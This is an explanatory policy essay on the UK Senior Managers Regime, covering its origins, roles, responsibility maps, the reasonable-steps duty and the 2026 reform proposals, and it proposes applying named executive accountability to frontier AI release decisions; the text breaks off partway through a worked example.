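# Named executive accountability for AI launch decisions: lessons from the UK Senior Managers Regime

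## What the Senior Managers Regime is, and what an AI release decision leaves on record

The Senior Managers Regime is the part of UK financial law that requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to tell their regulators which senior person is responsible for each part of the business. Senior managers are people in roles that the regulators designate as senior management functions, such as chief executive and chief risk officer. A regulator must approve each person before they take up the role. If the firm later breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, meaning the steps a competent person in the same role would have taken.

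The regime is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Under the Certification Regime, firms must certify each year that staff below senior manager level who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. A short set of Conduct Rules applies to almost everyone at a firm.

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises about 1,300 institutions, mainly banks and insurers. It aims to keep them stable so that a failure does not cost customers their money or damage the wider economy. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers. The Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* gives the example of a firm that misleads consumers. Both bodies regulate banks and insurers, while the FCA alone regulates most other firms. The FCA says it regulates the conduct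 of around 35,500 firms. The two bodies replaced a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, in 2013.

### Why Parliament wanted names

During the 2008 financial crisis the UK government bailed out several banks, at a cash cost that peaked at £133 billion, or more than £2,000 for every person in the country. The LIBOR scandal then revealed that bank staff had manipulated a benchmark interest rate used to price loans and other contracts around the world. Parliament responded in July 2012 by setting up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with members from both Houses. The Senior Managers Regime comes from the commission's final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013).

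The Commission's main complaint was that responsibility was hard to attribute to individuals. Regulators could already impose very large fines on individuals and ban them permanently from UK finance, and the Commission was not persuaded that they needed heavier civil penalties. But they had hardly ever used these powers against people at the top. The Commission said this was because they could rarely get past an "accountability firewall" of collective responsibility. The UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013) quotes the Commission's chairman, the MP Andrew Tyrie, complaining that senior figures had "continued to shelter" behind this firewall.

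Executives used two excuses. The first was that they had not known what was happening below them. The Commission thought this was often true but not always accidental, because people who expect no punishment for what they cannot see have a reason not to look. When executives could not claim ignorance, they used what the Commission named the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it together. They argued that no individual was to blame because everyone had taken part in the decision.

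Under the Approved Persons Regime, which came before the Senior Managers Regime, the regulator vetted people when they entered a post but did little afterwards. Nobody had to define what the person in the post was responsible for. After a failure, the regulator therefore had to work upwards from the misconduct through layers of delegation and committees, hoping to reach somebody senior.

The Commission proposed that banks assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would formally accept it. Boards and committees could still take decisions, and managers could still delegate work, but the named person would remain responsible. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," the Commission wrote. To create a written record, anyone giving up a responsibility would first prepare a handover certificate explaining how they had exercised it and which problems their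 successor should know about. The bank would keep the certificate where regulators could read it.

This diagnosis calls for some caution because it came from a political inquiry that relied on testimony and documents at a time of great public anger with banks, and the Commission had no comparison group of banks with named managers. The Commission also did not believe that naming managers would be enough. It pointed to insider trading, where criminal enforcement had improved more because regulators decided to put time and money into seeing cases through than because of new law. For banks, it also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that once regulators had won a case against a firm, a senior person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps. The law in force today does not go that far. The Commission made a good case that the lack of named managers had been one obstacle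 to enforcement, but left open how large an obstacle it was.

### Dates and recent changes

The FCA (2013) restated the diagnosis in its response that October, and Parliament passed the legislation in December. The rules took effect for banks on 7 March 2016. The FCA, in *Freedom of Information* (2020), a reply to a records request, counted the firms that came under them at each stage:

| From | Firms |
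|---|---|
| March 2016 | 811 banks, building societies and credit unions |
| December 2018 | 546 insurers |
| December 2019 | About 48,000 other firms |

According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, Parliament changed the law again in May 2016, requiring the regulators to extend the regime from banking to every firm authorised under the main financial services statute. Administrators of financial benchmarks were the last group to join, in December 2020.

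Ten years on, ministers and both regulators aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA went further and proposed to abolish the Certification Regime, and to let firms simply notify them of some senior appointments that now need approval. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 22 January 2027 and that the regulators hope to change the rules in the second half of that year. The proposals keep the naming of senior managers, and a manager appointed by notification would have the same duties as one approved by a regulator.

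Several respondents to the government's consultation said that the annual certificate had become a formality and gave little assurance beyond what firms already documented for themselves. Firms pay for the certificates and would like to stop, which is a reason to discount the complaint somewhat. Still, a signature that managers give thousands of times a year could easily become a formality.

### What happens when a developer releases an AI model

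The Senior Managers Regime does not apply to a company merely because it builds AI models. Using its central idea for AI releases is a proposal and is not part of UK law. The proposal concerns release decisions by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A release decision is a decision to make a model, or a materially changed version of one, available to users, whether they are the public or the company's own staff.

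A release decision starts with testing. Many developers have published a frontier AI safety policy, which sets out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. Developers have since revised some of them. Nine of the twelve relied on capability thresholds, which are descriptions, written in advance, of abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous without extra protection. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The dangers the policies most often covered were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

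Nine policies also set out when models would be tested, typically during training, before release and afterwards. Seven included a commitment to draw out the model's full abilities, because weak testing can make a model seem safer than it is. Nine had conditions under which the company would hold back a release. These are all promises about future conduct, and METR was comparing their wording. Only the documents from a particular release could show whether the company kept them for that model.

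The process after testing varies by company but is broadly similar. The testers pass their results to the team that owns the product and to colleagues in safety, security, legal and policy roles, who advise. Outside testers sometimes get early access and send in their own findings. An executive or a small leadership group then decides whether to release the model, delay it, or release it with restrictions such as filters or a limited list of customers. The company may well have set the launch date before the last results arrive, in which case the main question is whether the testers have found anything bad enough to change it.

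The process usually produces several documents:

| Document | What it contains | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Methods, scores, failed runs, the testers' own notes | Staff; outside testers see their own part |
| Safety framework assessment | A comparison of the results with the company's thresholds, and a judgement on whether the safeguards suffice | Staff; the public sometimes gets a summary |
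| Model card or system card | A description of the model, its tests, its known limits and its safeguards | Anyone |
| Minutes | Who attended, what they discussed, who objected | The participants, sometimes the board |
| Approval | The decision, its date, any conditions, and the person or group that took it | Staff |

The release record consists of the documents that the decision-makers relied on, together with the decision, its reasons and any dissent. Outsiders normally see a small part of it. They can read the system card, which is the company's summary of its results, and the safety policy, which contains the company's rules and which California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish. The minutes and the approval could show who decided and over whose objections, but they generally stay inside the company unless a regulator, a court or a leak brings them out. Some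 of the secrecy has a good reason, since a full test report on cyberattacks could help an attacker.

These outsiders are in one way worse off than the old bank regulators, who could at least demand a firm's papers. But access to the papers might not be enough, since even the regulators often could not find a person who was accountable for the decision.

### Informative records and honest records

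Two qualities of a release record matter here, informativeness and honesty, and they are easy to confuse. A record is informative if a reader who was absent can tell from it what the decision-makers knew, what they did not know and why they decided as they did. It is honest if it matches what its writers knew and doubted at the time, so an honest record can turn out to be wrong. Testers who sincerely believed that a model was harmless, and wrote that down, kept an honest record even if the model later did damage.

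An invented case shows the difference between the two. A developer plans to spend two weeks testing a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but has time for only four days because nobody will delay the launch. The lead tester tells the executive in charge that she believes the model would have done noticeably better with more time and better tools. The committee approves the release anyway.

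Suppose the minutes record only that testing was shorter than planned, a reviewer had reservations, and the committee approved the release. This record is honest but nearly useless, because a reader a year later cannot tell how much testing the company skipped, what the reservations were, or what the committee thought outweighed them.

Now suppose the company instead files sixty pages containing every test with its score to one decimal place, a table that pairs each risk with a safeguard, eleven signatures, and a conclusion that the testers were confident the results captured the model's full abilities. The lead tester was not confident, and the executive who signed knew it. A reader will learn a lot about the tests but will be misled about the most important point, which is how confident the testers were.

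The second fault is also harder to catch than the first. Anyone who reads the three-line minutes can see that something is missing, but the sixty pages look excellent, and it would take a witness, an old message or an accident to expose the fault in them. The Parliamentary Commission found a similar problem in the banks. It described "Potemkin villages", arrangements that gave the appearance of control without the reality, and found that much of the standard system for managing risk had become box-ticking. A rule that only demanded more documents from AI developers might therefore fix the first fault and make the second more common.

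Naming an executive who answers for a release decision is a different kind of remedy because it changes what that person stands to lose. The executive would have a reason to demand bad news before the release, but also a reason to prefer hearing it in conversation rather than in writing. If a frontier AI developer had to name such a person for every release, would someone who wasn't there learn more from the release record? And would that record come closer to what the people involved knew and doubted, given that the named executive has the most to lose from a written doubt?

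## How a named person is tied to an area of responsibility

The Senior Managers Regime gives regulators a named person to start from when they investigate a failure. To make this possible, a firm has to match its people to a list of roles, get them approved, divide its responsibilities among them and record who holds each one.

The fullest version of these rules applies to banks. Part of it is in the FCA Handbook of rules and guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has its own rulebook and explains how it interprets those rules in *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), a supervisory statement known in the industry as SS28/15. Its current text took effect on 24 April 2026. Insurers follow similar rules, as do larger FCA-only firms (called "enhanced firms" by the FCA). Smaller FCA-only firms have fewer roles and do not need a responsibilities map.

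### Roles and approval

The list for banks has twenty numbered senior management functions, or SMFs. Fourteen are executive jobs, such as chief executive (SMF1), chief risk officer (SMF4) and chief operations officer (SMF24). The other six belong to non-executive directors who chair the board or one of its committees, or who act as senior independent director. Some of the twenty exist only at credit unions or UK branches of foreign banks.

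A bank must have three different people as chief executive, finance chief and chair. It needs a holder for most other roles only if somebody does that job, so a small bank may have few senior managers beyond those three. The head of a business area qualifies as "head of key business area" only if the area has at least £10 billion of assets and brings in more than a fifth of the firm's (or its group's) gross revenue. Many business areas that could cause serious trouble fall below these thresholds, and somebody else has to be responsible for them.

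Each role comes with a responsibility that the firm cannot take away. The head of internal audit answers for internal audit even if the firm assigns that person no other responsibilities. The role also goes to the most senior person in the area. If a bank's head of technology reports to its chief operating officer, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects only the chief operating officer to hold the chief operations role (SMF24). The named person therefore has the authority to decide, but may well know less about the systems than the person who reports to them.

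When a firm applies for a regulator's approval of a candidate, it sends a statement of responsibilities so that the regulator can judge the candidate against the actual job. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) gives a median decision time of 28 days for the three months to February 2026, down from 62 days a year earlier. The FCA's public register shows who holds a role, but not what their statement contains. The approval later serves as proof that the person held the role and from what date, but it is poor evidence of how well they did the job.

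Firms can also appoint a stand-in without approval if an absence is temporary or they could not reasonably have foreseen it. Until April 2026 the stand-in could serve for only twelve weeks. Now the firm has twelve weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides, which by law can take another three months. An unapproved person could therefore run a bank's risk department for nearly half a year. Since April, however, the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, the standards of behaviour for senior managers, have also applied to stand-ins.

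### Prescribed responsibilities and the role for everything else

The regulators also list responsibilities that a firm must give to named senior managers whatever its structure. For banks, the PRA's rules contain 30 of these prescribed responsibilities and the FCA adds two, on financial crime and on looking after clients' money and assets. Not every bank needs all of them, and those with assets of £250 million or less allocate only nine of the PRA's. The list includes the accuracy of the firm's financial reporting, its plan for recovering from a crisis and its compliance with the rules on outsourcing. Each responsibility should go to the senior manager whose job is closest to it.

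The prescribed list leaves out much of what a bank does, including payment services, market-making and human resources. The FCA Handbook fills the gap by requiring banks, insurers and enhanced firms to have a senior manager with overall responsibility for every activity, business area and management function. If the person who runs one of these areas holds no other designated role, the firm must get them approved for SMF18, the "other overall responsibility" function. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) describes the holder as the most senior individual reporting to the firm's governing body on that area.

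Under SMF18, a bank whose payments fail cannot claim that nobody was responsible for them, because leaving an area without an owner is itself a breach. But the rules bar SMF18 holders at banks from taking prescribed responsibilities, so the person who runs an area day to day may not be the one accountable for the prescribed responsibility closest to it. Since 10 July 2026, the FCA has let SMF18 holders at FCA-only firms take any prescribed responsibility.

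### The statement of responsibilities and the responsibilities map

Each statement of responsibilities lists the prescribed responsibilities that one person holds and any business areas they run. Another part covers specific, often time-limited projects, such as a major overhaul of IT systems, a complicated takeover or fixes required by a regulator. This part comes closest to making a named person responsible for a single launch decision, although the PRA wants firms to include only projects of some size and duration.

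The PRA suggests using up to 300 words for each responsibility in a manager's statement of responsibilities. It expects the text to cover what the person is responsible for and leave out how they do the work. A statement can therefore show that a manager was responsible for an IT project, but not whether they asked the right questions about it. That evidence has to come from minutes, emails and reports.

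The PRA also thinks that a statement of responsibilities can record many of the undertakings about future work that supervisors used to collect through ad hoc attestations, in which a named person signed that something was true or would happen. This puts the undertakings in one place. The PRA excludes attestations about the past, because a list of responsibilities is the wrong place to certify past events.

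The responsibilities map covers the whole firm. There is no template, and most maps probably combine text with organisation charts. The map must include the allocation of responsibilities, the reporting lines (including those that run abroad), the decisions the board keeps for itself and its main committees' terms of reference. When managers share or divide a responsibility, the map must show why, and how each of them is expected to carry it out.

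Only the firm and the regulators see these documents. In an investigation, they help to establish who was responsible, as the statement of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, did after its failed IT migration in 2018. But the Prudential Regulation Authority treats responsibility as a question of fact and may look beyond the documents if they do not match what people actually did. This helps a regulator when a firm's paperwork is wrong, and it can also help a manager whose name the firm has put against work that somebody else controlled.

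### Handover notes

The rule in the FCA Handbook is looser than the handover certificate that the Parliamentary Commission proposed. A firm must take all reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need. The FCA considers a note from the outgoing manager an obvious way to do this but accepts that it will sometimes be impractical. Under the guidance, the information should include judgement and opinion as well as facts and figures, and a view on what the successor should deal with first. The firm must also keep records of how it complied.

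The handover note normally stays inside the firm unless a regulator asks for it. It can later prove what the new manager knew on their first day, and therefore how long they had to fix a problem. It is also evidence against its author. A departing manager who writes "the backup system has never passed a full test" warns the successor but also admits to knowing about the problem and leaving it unfixed. If the manager omits the sentence, the successor can say that nobody warned them. Which risk seems worse probably depends on how likely the manager thinks the system is to fail.

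### Where naming breaks down

The PRA uses "share" to mean that each person answers for the whole responsibility, and "split" to mean that each answers for a part. Banks can share roles and prescribed responsibilities but generally cannot split them. The exception is SMF24, which up to three equally senior people may split, for example into operations and technology.

The PRA gives the example of two equal co-heads of a wholesale bank, one of whom concentrates on equities and the other on bonds, currencies and commodities. Both are formally responsible for the whole business. If a breach happens in equities, the PRA may consider who concentrated on what when it decides whether each of them took reasonable steps. That seems fair to the co-head who concentrated on the other markets, but it means that a shared responsibility can start to look like a split one just when somebody has to answer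 for it. A true split has a different weakness, because a failure can involve both managers' areas. If a supplier's software brings down a payment system, the managers for technology and for outsourcing can each blame the other. This problem may be more common at FCA-only firms, since the FCA now gives guidance on when they may split prescribed responsibilities.

A senior executive at a parent company in New York or Frankfurt may decide how a UK bank runs its business without having a job there. The "group entity senior manager" function (SMF7) covers such people. The PRA is interested in those who carry out the group's strategy in the UK firm, or who could otherwise affect the firm's safety, and who have not delegated the decision to a senior manager in the UK. Setting global strategy from abroad is not enough by itself. A group executive who runs a business line that is very important in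 Britain probably counts, but one who only occasionally attends the UK board probably does not.

Much depends on the word "influence", which is open to interpretation. In the 2025 consultation, seven firms or trade bodies told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that its new guidance would materially increase the number of senior managers. Five objected to the PRA identifying SMF7 holders itself. The PRA replied that it had always been able to do so, and that its earlier wording had led some firms to think only they could choose. It expects to use the power only in exceptional cases. In April it also extended SMF7 to controllers, meaning large shareholders and others with control over a firm, if they are involved in day-to-day management.

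A group executive can usually argue that they only advised and the UK chief executive decided, and the chief executive may find it hard to prove otherwise if the instruction came by telephone. The regime has a suitable role for such an executive, but it depends on the firm to recognise that somebody fills it.

The PRA does not accept statements that read like generic job descriptions, such as one for a committee chair that merely cites the committee's terms of reference. It also warns against long statements full of caveats, and does not let firms use additional text to weaken a prescribed responsibility. Firms have reason to write generic statements because they are easy to write and never go out of date, while a manager's lawyer will want to add exceptions. A reader of one statement often cannot tell whether the wording is vague because the drafting was lazy or because the firm had never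 decided who was responsible for the area.

When firms reorganise, they move responsibilities faster than they update documents. The 2026 changes make this long-standing problem worse, at least in the regulator's copy of the documents.

### What changed in April 2026

Firms used to send the regulators a revised statement or map whenever a significant change occurred. Since 24 April they have had up to six months to do so, and if several changes happen in that time they need to send only the latest version. They can still report each change as it happens, and may have to send the documents sooner if a supervisor asks or after a wide reorganisation. Within the firm, statements and maps must still be up to date "at all times", a phrase the PRA kept after a respondent asked for its removal, and firms should record a new allocation of prescribed responsibilities as soon as practicable.

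Suppose a bank moves payments from manager A to manager B on 1 March, and from B to C on 1 June. In August it sends the regulator statements that give payments to C. If payments went wrong in April, the regulator's file still shows A in charge for that month, because the bank may never have filed anything that gave payments to B. The bank's internal records should show that B was in charge, if they were kept properly.

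The Financial Conduct Authority reports that some firms preferred the old system, warning that the new one could lead to missed deadlines, misaligned records, and statements of responsibilities that no longer match the responsibilities map. Others said the savings would be modest because they would still have to maintain a full set of statements.

### What the regulators propose for 2027

The proposals in the October consultations (the FCA's CP26/37 and the PRA's CP14/26) would end the updates altogether. According to the National Law Review (2026), a firm would still file a statement for most senior managers, but it would record later changes itself instead of notifying the regulators, and it would keep old statements for six years. The same would apply to maps. The Legal 500's *Financial Conduct Authority And Prudential Regulation Authority Propose Significant Streamlining* (2026) adds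 that firms would have to give the regulators their current versions on request.

The other main proposals also affect who gets named and how:

| Part of the regime | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Approval | Notification would replace approval for the head of internal audit, the chairs of board committees and the senior independent director. The PRA would add others, such as heads of key business areas |
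| Prescribed responsibilities | The FCA would remove nine and keep four: compliance with the regime itself, financial crime, client money and, at enhanced firms, oversight of outsourced internal audit |
| SMF18 | Removed, with its responsibilities passing to other senior managers |
| SMF7 | The FCA would limit it at FCA-only firms to people whose group job matches a role that needs approval in the UK, such as chief executive. The PRA would add a notified version, SMF7a, for other influential people |
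| Temporary cover | Eighteen weeks to apply, up from twelve |
| Certification Regime | Abolished. It covers about 139,000 people |

Published summaries differ on which firms the removal of SMF18 affects. The National Law Review limits it to firms that only the FCA regulates. In *The End Of Certification?* (2026), A&O Shearman describes SMF18 as a source of many applications at banks and insurers too, and expects them to reallocate its responsibilities. A&O Shearman's reading looks more likely. Only the FCA approves SMF18 appointments, even at banks, which may explain the confusion.

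The regulators want to remove SMF18 because they think firms have overused it as a catch-all and ended up with more senior managers than they need. They may be right, since a long list of names does not by itself make anybody more accountable. But the work of SMF18 holders will move to fewer, more senior managers, and the FCA proposes to let those managers rely more on delegation. A chief executive who personally answers for payments, human resources and marketing on top of everything else will know little about each of them. The Parliamentary Commission complained about senior people who did not know what happened below them, and this change could bring back some of that problem.

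Many of the proposals need new legislation. The duty to submit a revised statement after a significant change, for example, is in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in May 2026, which would let the regulators set such detail in their rules instead. The government argues that Parliament put the detail in the statute when confidence in financial regulation was low, and that a decade of experience has shown where the law is too rigid. The Bill had not received Royal Assent as of 23 November, according to the Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). The regulators hope to publish final rules by 30 June 2027 and bring them in about six months later. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) considers it likely that the Bill will have passed by then. Until the rules change, the six-month deadline applies.

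### Is the regulator's file worth keeping?

Firms have a reasonable case for less paperwork. The filed statement is not conclusive, so an investigating regulator has to look at the firm's own records anyway. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to use statements as working documents for planning successions and training managers, and a document that staff use may be more accurate than one the compliance department writes for a regulator.

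Ending the updates would probably save little, however. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports an FCA estimate that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the proposals would cut this by about 53%, or roughly £230 million. Abolishing the Certification Regime accounts for £133 million of that, and the remaining £97 million or so is spread across all the other changes, including this one.

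The regulator would lose a dated copy that the firm cannot alter. If a chief risk officer took office in 2028 and had a very different job by 2033, the regulator might still hold only the 2028 statement. To find out who answered for what in 2031, it would have to rely on the firm it was investigating, which by then might have lost the file, merged with a competitor or collapsed. Regular filing also makes someone at the firm check the document. Six years is also a fairly short time to keep old versions, because the regulators' six-year time limit for acting against an individual starts when they learn of the misconduct, which can be long after it happened.

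The proposal gives up too much for what it saves. A yearly upload of every current statement and map, with no form or supervisory review, would cost firms little and give the regulators a date-stamped copy outside the firm. It would miss changes made between uploads, as the present six-month system can, but it would limit how outdated the regulators' records could become.

Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warning that unsuitable people could get through if firms were allowed to notify regulators of appointments instead of seeking approval. Firms would still have to vet candidates, and both regulators could insist on approval in exceptional cases.

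### Four other countries

Australia, Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore have comparable regimes, which differ both in the paperwork and in what a named individual stands to lose.

| Regime | What firms write down | Does the individual risk a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: Financial Accountability Regime (banks from 2024, insurers and pension funds from 2025) | A register of accountable people. Larger firms also file a statement for each person and a map | Not for breaching their personal duties. They risk disqualification and the loss of deferred bonuses |
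| Ireland: Senior Executive Accountability Regime (from 2024) | A statement of responsibilities for each senior role and a map | Yes, up to €1 million |
| Hong Kong: Managers-in-Charge regime for securities firms (from 2017) | The managers in charge of eight core functions, with an organisation chart, filed with the regulator | Yes, up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is greater |
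| Singapore: Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct (from 2021) | Who the senior managers are, what each answers for and how the firm's management is structured | Not for departing from the guidelines, which are not legally binding |

The UK sets no upper limit on fines for senior managers. Australia's government considered fining individuals for breaching their own duties but dropped the idea before the law passed, so research on bankers under the Australian rules mostly shows how they respond to threats to their jobs and bonuses. If the 2027 proposals go through, the UK will move closer to Singapore, where firms keep their own records of who is responsible for what, but it will still have a power to fine individuals that Singapore's guidelines don't provide.

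## What the duty to take reasonable steps requires

A regulator can penalise the person responsible for an area only if it also has a legal ground, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 provides three. Section 66A, *Misconduct* (2020), sets out the FCA's grounds, and section 66B gives the PRA a matching set. Two of the grounds, breaking a conduct rule and being "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm (roughly, taking part in it while knowing the facts), can apply to other staff as well as senior managers. The third, the duty of responsibility, applies only to senior managers.

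### The elements of the duty

To penalise somebody under the duty, a regulator has to prove four things:

- The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
- The person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach, or to stop it continuing.

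For this purpose, a senior manager is someone with a regulator's approval for the role. On that wording, an unapproved stand-in is subject to the Senior Manager Conduct Rules but not to the duty.

The Prudential Regulation Authority refuses to set a minimum level of seriousness for the breach, but it must also be satisfied that action against the person is appropriate, so a trivial breach is unlikely to lead to a fine. A firm may settle a case to be rid of it while the manager still believes that nobody broke a rule. The regulator may then have to prove the breach again in a case against the manager, because under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of the FCA's manual on penalties, findings in a case to which the manager was not a party do not bind the manager.

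More than one manager can be responsible for an activity, and the PRA then considers whether to pursue one, some or all of them.

The last element is the most open to argument. The FCA compares the manager with a competent person in the same role, taking account of the manager's responsibilities and circumstances at the time but making no allowance for incompetence. A finance chief who did not understand the bank's accounts could not use that as an excuse.

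### Why the regulator has to prove it

In 2013, Parliament passed a version of the duty that reversed the burden of proof on reasonable steps, as the Parliamentary Commission had advised. Venkata (2016) notes in *A change of heart* that the government and both regulators had supported this. But on 15 October 2015, less than five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversal. The present wording, which requires the regulator to prove all four elements, took effect on 10 May 2016.

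The Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) gives the official reasons for dropping the reversed burden of proof. The government was about to extend the regime to the whole industry, and it thought the reversal disproportionate for small firms with simple hierarchies, including credit unions with volunteer senior managers. It also wanted a single standard so that firms could not gain by moving business to wherever the rules were lighter. These are good reasons not to apply the reversal to a credit union, but they do little to explain why the government also dropped it for the largest banks, whose executives the Commission had mainly complained about. The regime already requires more of large firms in other respects.

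Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, gave MPs a better argument five days later, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015). People in the industry were already asking him which documents would satisfy the test, and whether a risk appetite statement and a risk committee would each earn a tick. Bailey thought this would turn a judgement into a checklist. He also worried about human rights challenges, and did not want a successor to have to tell Parliament that the power had never been usable. He said that the regulators would make the judgement again if they carried the burden of proof.

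Bailey was probably right about the temptation to build a thick file, but moving the burden of proof only weakens it. A manager who fears an investigation will want one no matter who has to prove the case.

Peers argued more about fairness. In the November debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015), several Conservatives defended the presumption of innocence, and Lord Garel-Jones added that foreign bankers might have refused to work in London under a reversed burden of proof. Parallel Parliament's record of the December debate includes a good reply to the point about innocence. The regulator would still have had to prove the breach and the manager's responsibility, and the law often requires people to prove a defence once the other side has proved its case.

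Lord McFall, a Labour peer who had sat on the Commission, cited the Swiss bank UBS, where a trader had lost more than $2 billion. According to McFall, Tracey McDermott of the FCA told a sub-committee that the regulator had looked into it but the trail "went cold" because the organisation chart was not good enough to identify anybody culpable. McDermott had also said that the regulator had to show that an individual had fallen below a reasonable standard. McFall concluded that the Bill would bring back the old regime because it kept this standard.

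McFall went too far, because the new regime deals with one of the two obstacles McDermott described. Statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps make it much easier to find the right person. But the regulator still has to show which steps a competent manager would have taken that the manager under investigation did not, so dropping the reversal of the burden of proof was a real concession to managers.

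The PRA and the FCA changed their minds and backed the removal. Andrew Tyrie, who had chaired the Commission, told the Commons that many MPs "would be in a different place" if the regulators had not done so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords] Debate* (2016).

### Conduct Rules 2 and 4

Two of the Senior Manager Conduct Rules are easy to confuse with the duty of responsibility:

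| | Duty of responsibility | Conduct Rule 2 | Conduct Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manager must do | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches by the firm in his or her area | Take reasonable steps to see that the area complies with regulation | Tell the regulators what they would reasonably expect to know |
| Source | The Act itself | The regulators' rules | The regulators' rules |
| Must the firm have broken a rule? | Yes | No | No |
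| Who has to prove the case? | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

The duty and Rule 2 require almost the same behaviour, and a regulator can use both in one case. Rule 2 is simpler to enforce because the regulator does not have to prove a breach by the firm. The standard of blame is also very similar. In conduct rule cases, the FCA looks for behaviour that was deliberate or fell below what was reasonable in all the circumstances. The PRA relied on Rule 2 when it fined Carlos Abarca of TSB. It also tested the "reasonable steps" of a former bank chief executive, Mr Hunter, under the conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*.

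Rule 4 requires managers to be open with the regulators. A manager who does everything possible to repair a faulty system can still break the rule by keeping quiet about the fault. Telling the regulator does not excuse the manager from trying to repair it.

### The criminal offence

Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* goes much further than any of these rules and carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the section covers banks, building societies and investment firms that the PRA regulates. A senior manager commits the offence by taking or agreeing to a decision that causes such an institution to fail, or by not taking available steps to prevent the decision. The manager must have known at the time that the decision might cause the failure, and their conduct must have fallen "far below" what one could reasonably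 expect.

Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for the offence. There is no public report of a case, though no official statement rules one out. The offence dates only from March 2016, so it does not cover the decisions that led to the 2008 crisis. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a bank failed and that one decision caused the failure. In England and Wales, only the FCA, the PRA and the Secretary of State can start a case without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

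Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, note that the Commission knew prosecutions would be difficult but hoped the offence would make managers "pause for thought". They shared that hope but saw a risk if prosecutors never used the offence, or used it and lost. The offence also has a weakness that the duty of responsibility avoids. A manager who did not see the danger cannot be guilty, even if a competent manager would have seen it, which gives executives a reason not to ask about dangers.

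### What the regulators weigh

The FCA lists eighteen factors for judging reasonable steps, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has shorter lists that cover much of the same ground. None of the lists is meant to be complete, and the PRA makes clear that it offers no safe harbour, so no set of steps guarantees protection. Following the firm's procedures helps a manager only if doing so was appropriate in the circumstances.

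Both regulators consider what the manager knew and what the manager should have known, so ignorance is a poor defence. They also consider how long the manager had been in the role and the quality of the handover. A manager in her third week can reasonably know less than one in her third year.

Senior managers may delegate work if it is reasonable to do so and the person they choose has the skill, seniority and time for it. They must then supervise the work and keep an appropriate understanding of it.

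Managers should question the information they receive and check it against other sources where appropriate. A manager who is not an expert should ask for an adequate explanation or get an independent opinion. The FCA specifically mentions poor monitoring of highly profitable business, where managers may be least inclined to ask questions.

The PRA looks at the options the manager had at the time and how quickly he or she could have acted. It may also ask whether the manager based priorities on a proper assessment of the risks.

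Managers who take part in a group decision about their area should inform themselves first and contribute with care. The PRA holds them accountable for their own contribution and for how they carry out the decision.

### A deputy's report

Suppose the senior manager for a bank's lending business asks her deputy whether a new system checks borrowers' incomes properly. The deputy, who has done similar work for fifteen years and has a good record, says it does. After the launch, the bank discovers that it has made thousands of loans in breach of the rules because the system skips the check for self-employed applicants.

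The manager probably took reasonable steps if she met her deputy regularly, asked him what the tests had covered and got an answer that a competent manager could have believed, even though it was wrong.

Now suppose page nine of the deputy's report said the testers had not yet tried the system on self-employed applicants, and the manager approved the launch an hour after receiving the report. She can no longer rely on her deputy's competence, because he told her about the gap and she did nothing about it.

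In a third version, the report leaves out the gap in the tests, but two branch managers have emailed her about loans that looked strange. This case is harder to judge because it depends on whether a competent manager would have connected the emails with the new system, and reasonable people could disagree about that. A regulator would know by then that the emails mattered, and would have to try to read them as she did on the day they arrived.

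### An outvoted manager

In the second case, the senior manager for international payments wants to postpone the bank's entry into a new country because he has only half the staff he needs to check payments against sanctions lists. He brings the figures to the executive committee, which outvotes him by six to one. The bank opens on schedule and soon lets through payments it should have stopped.

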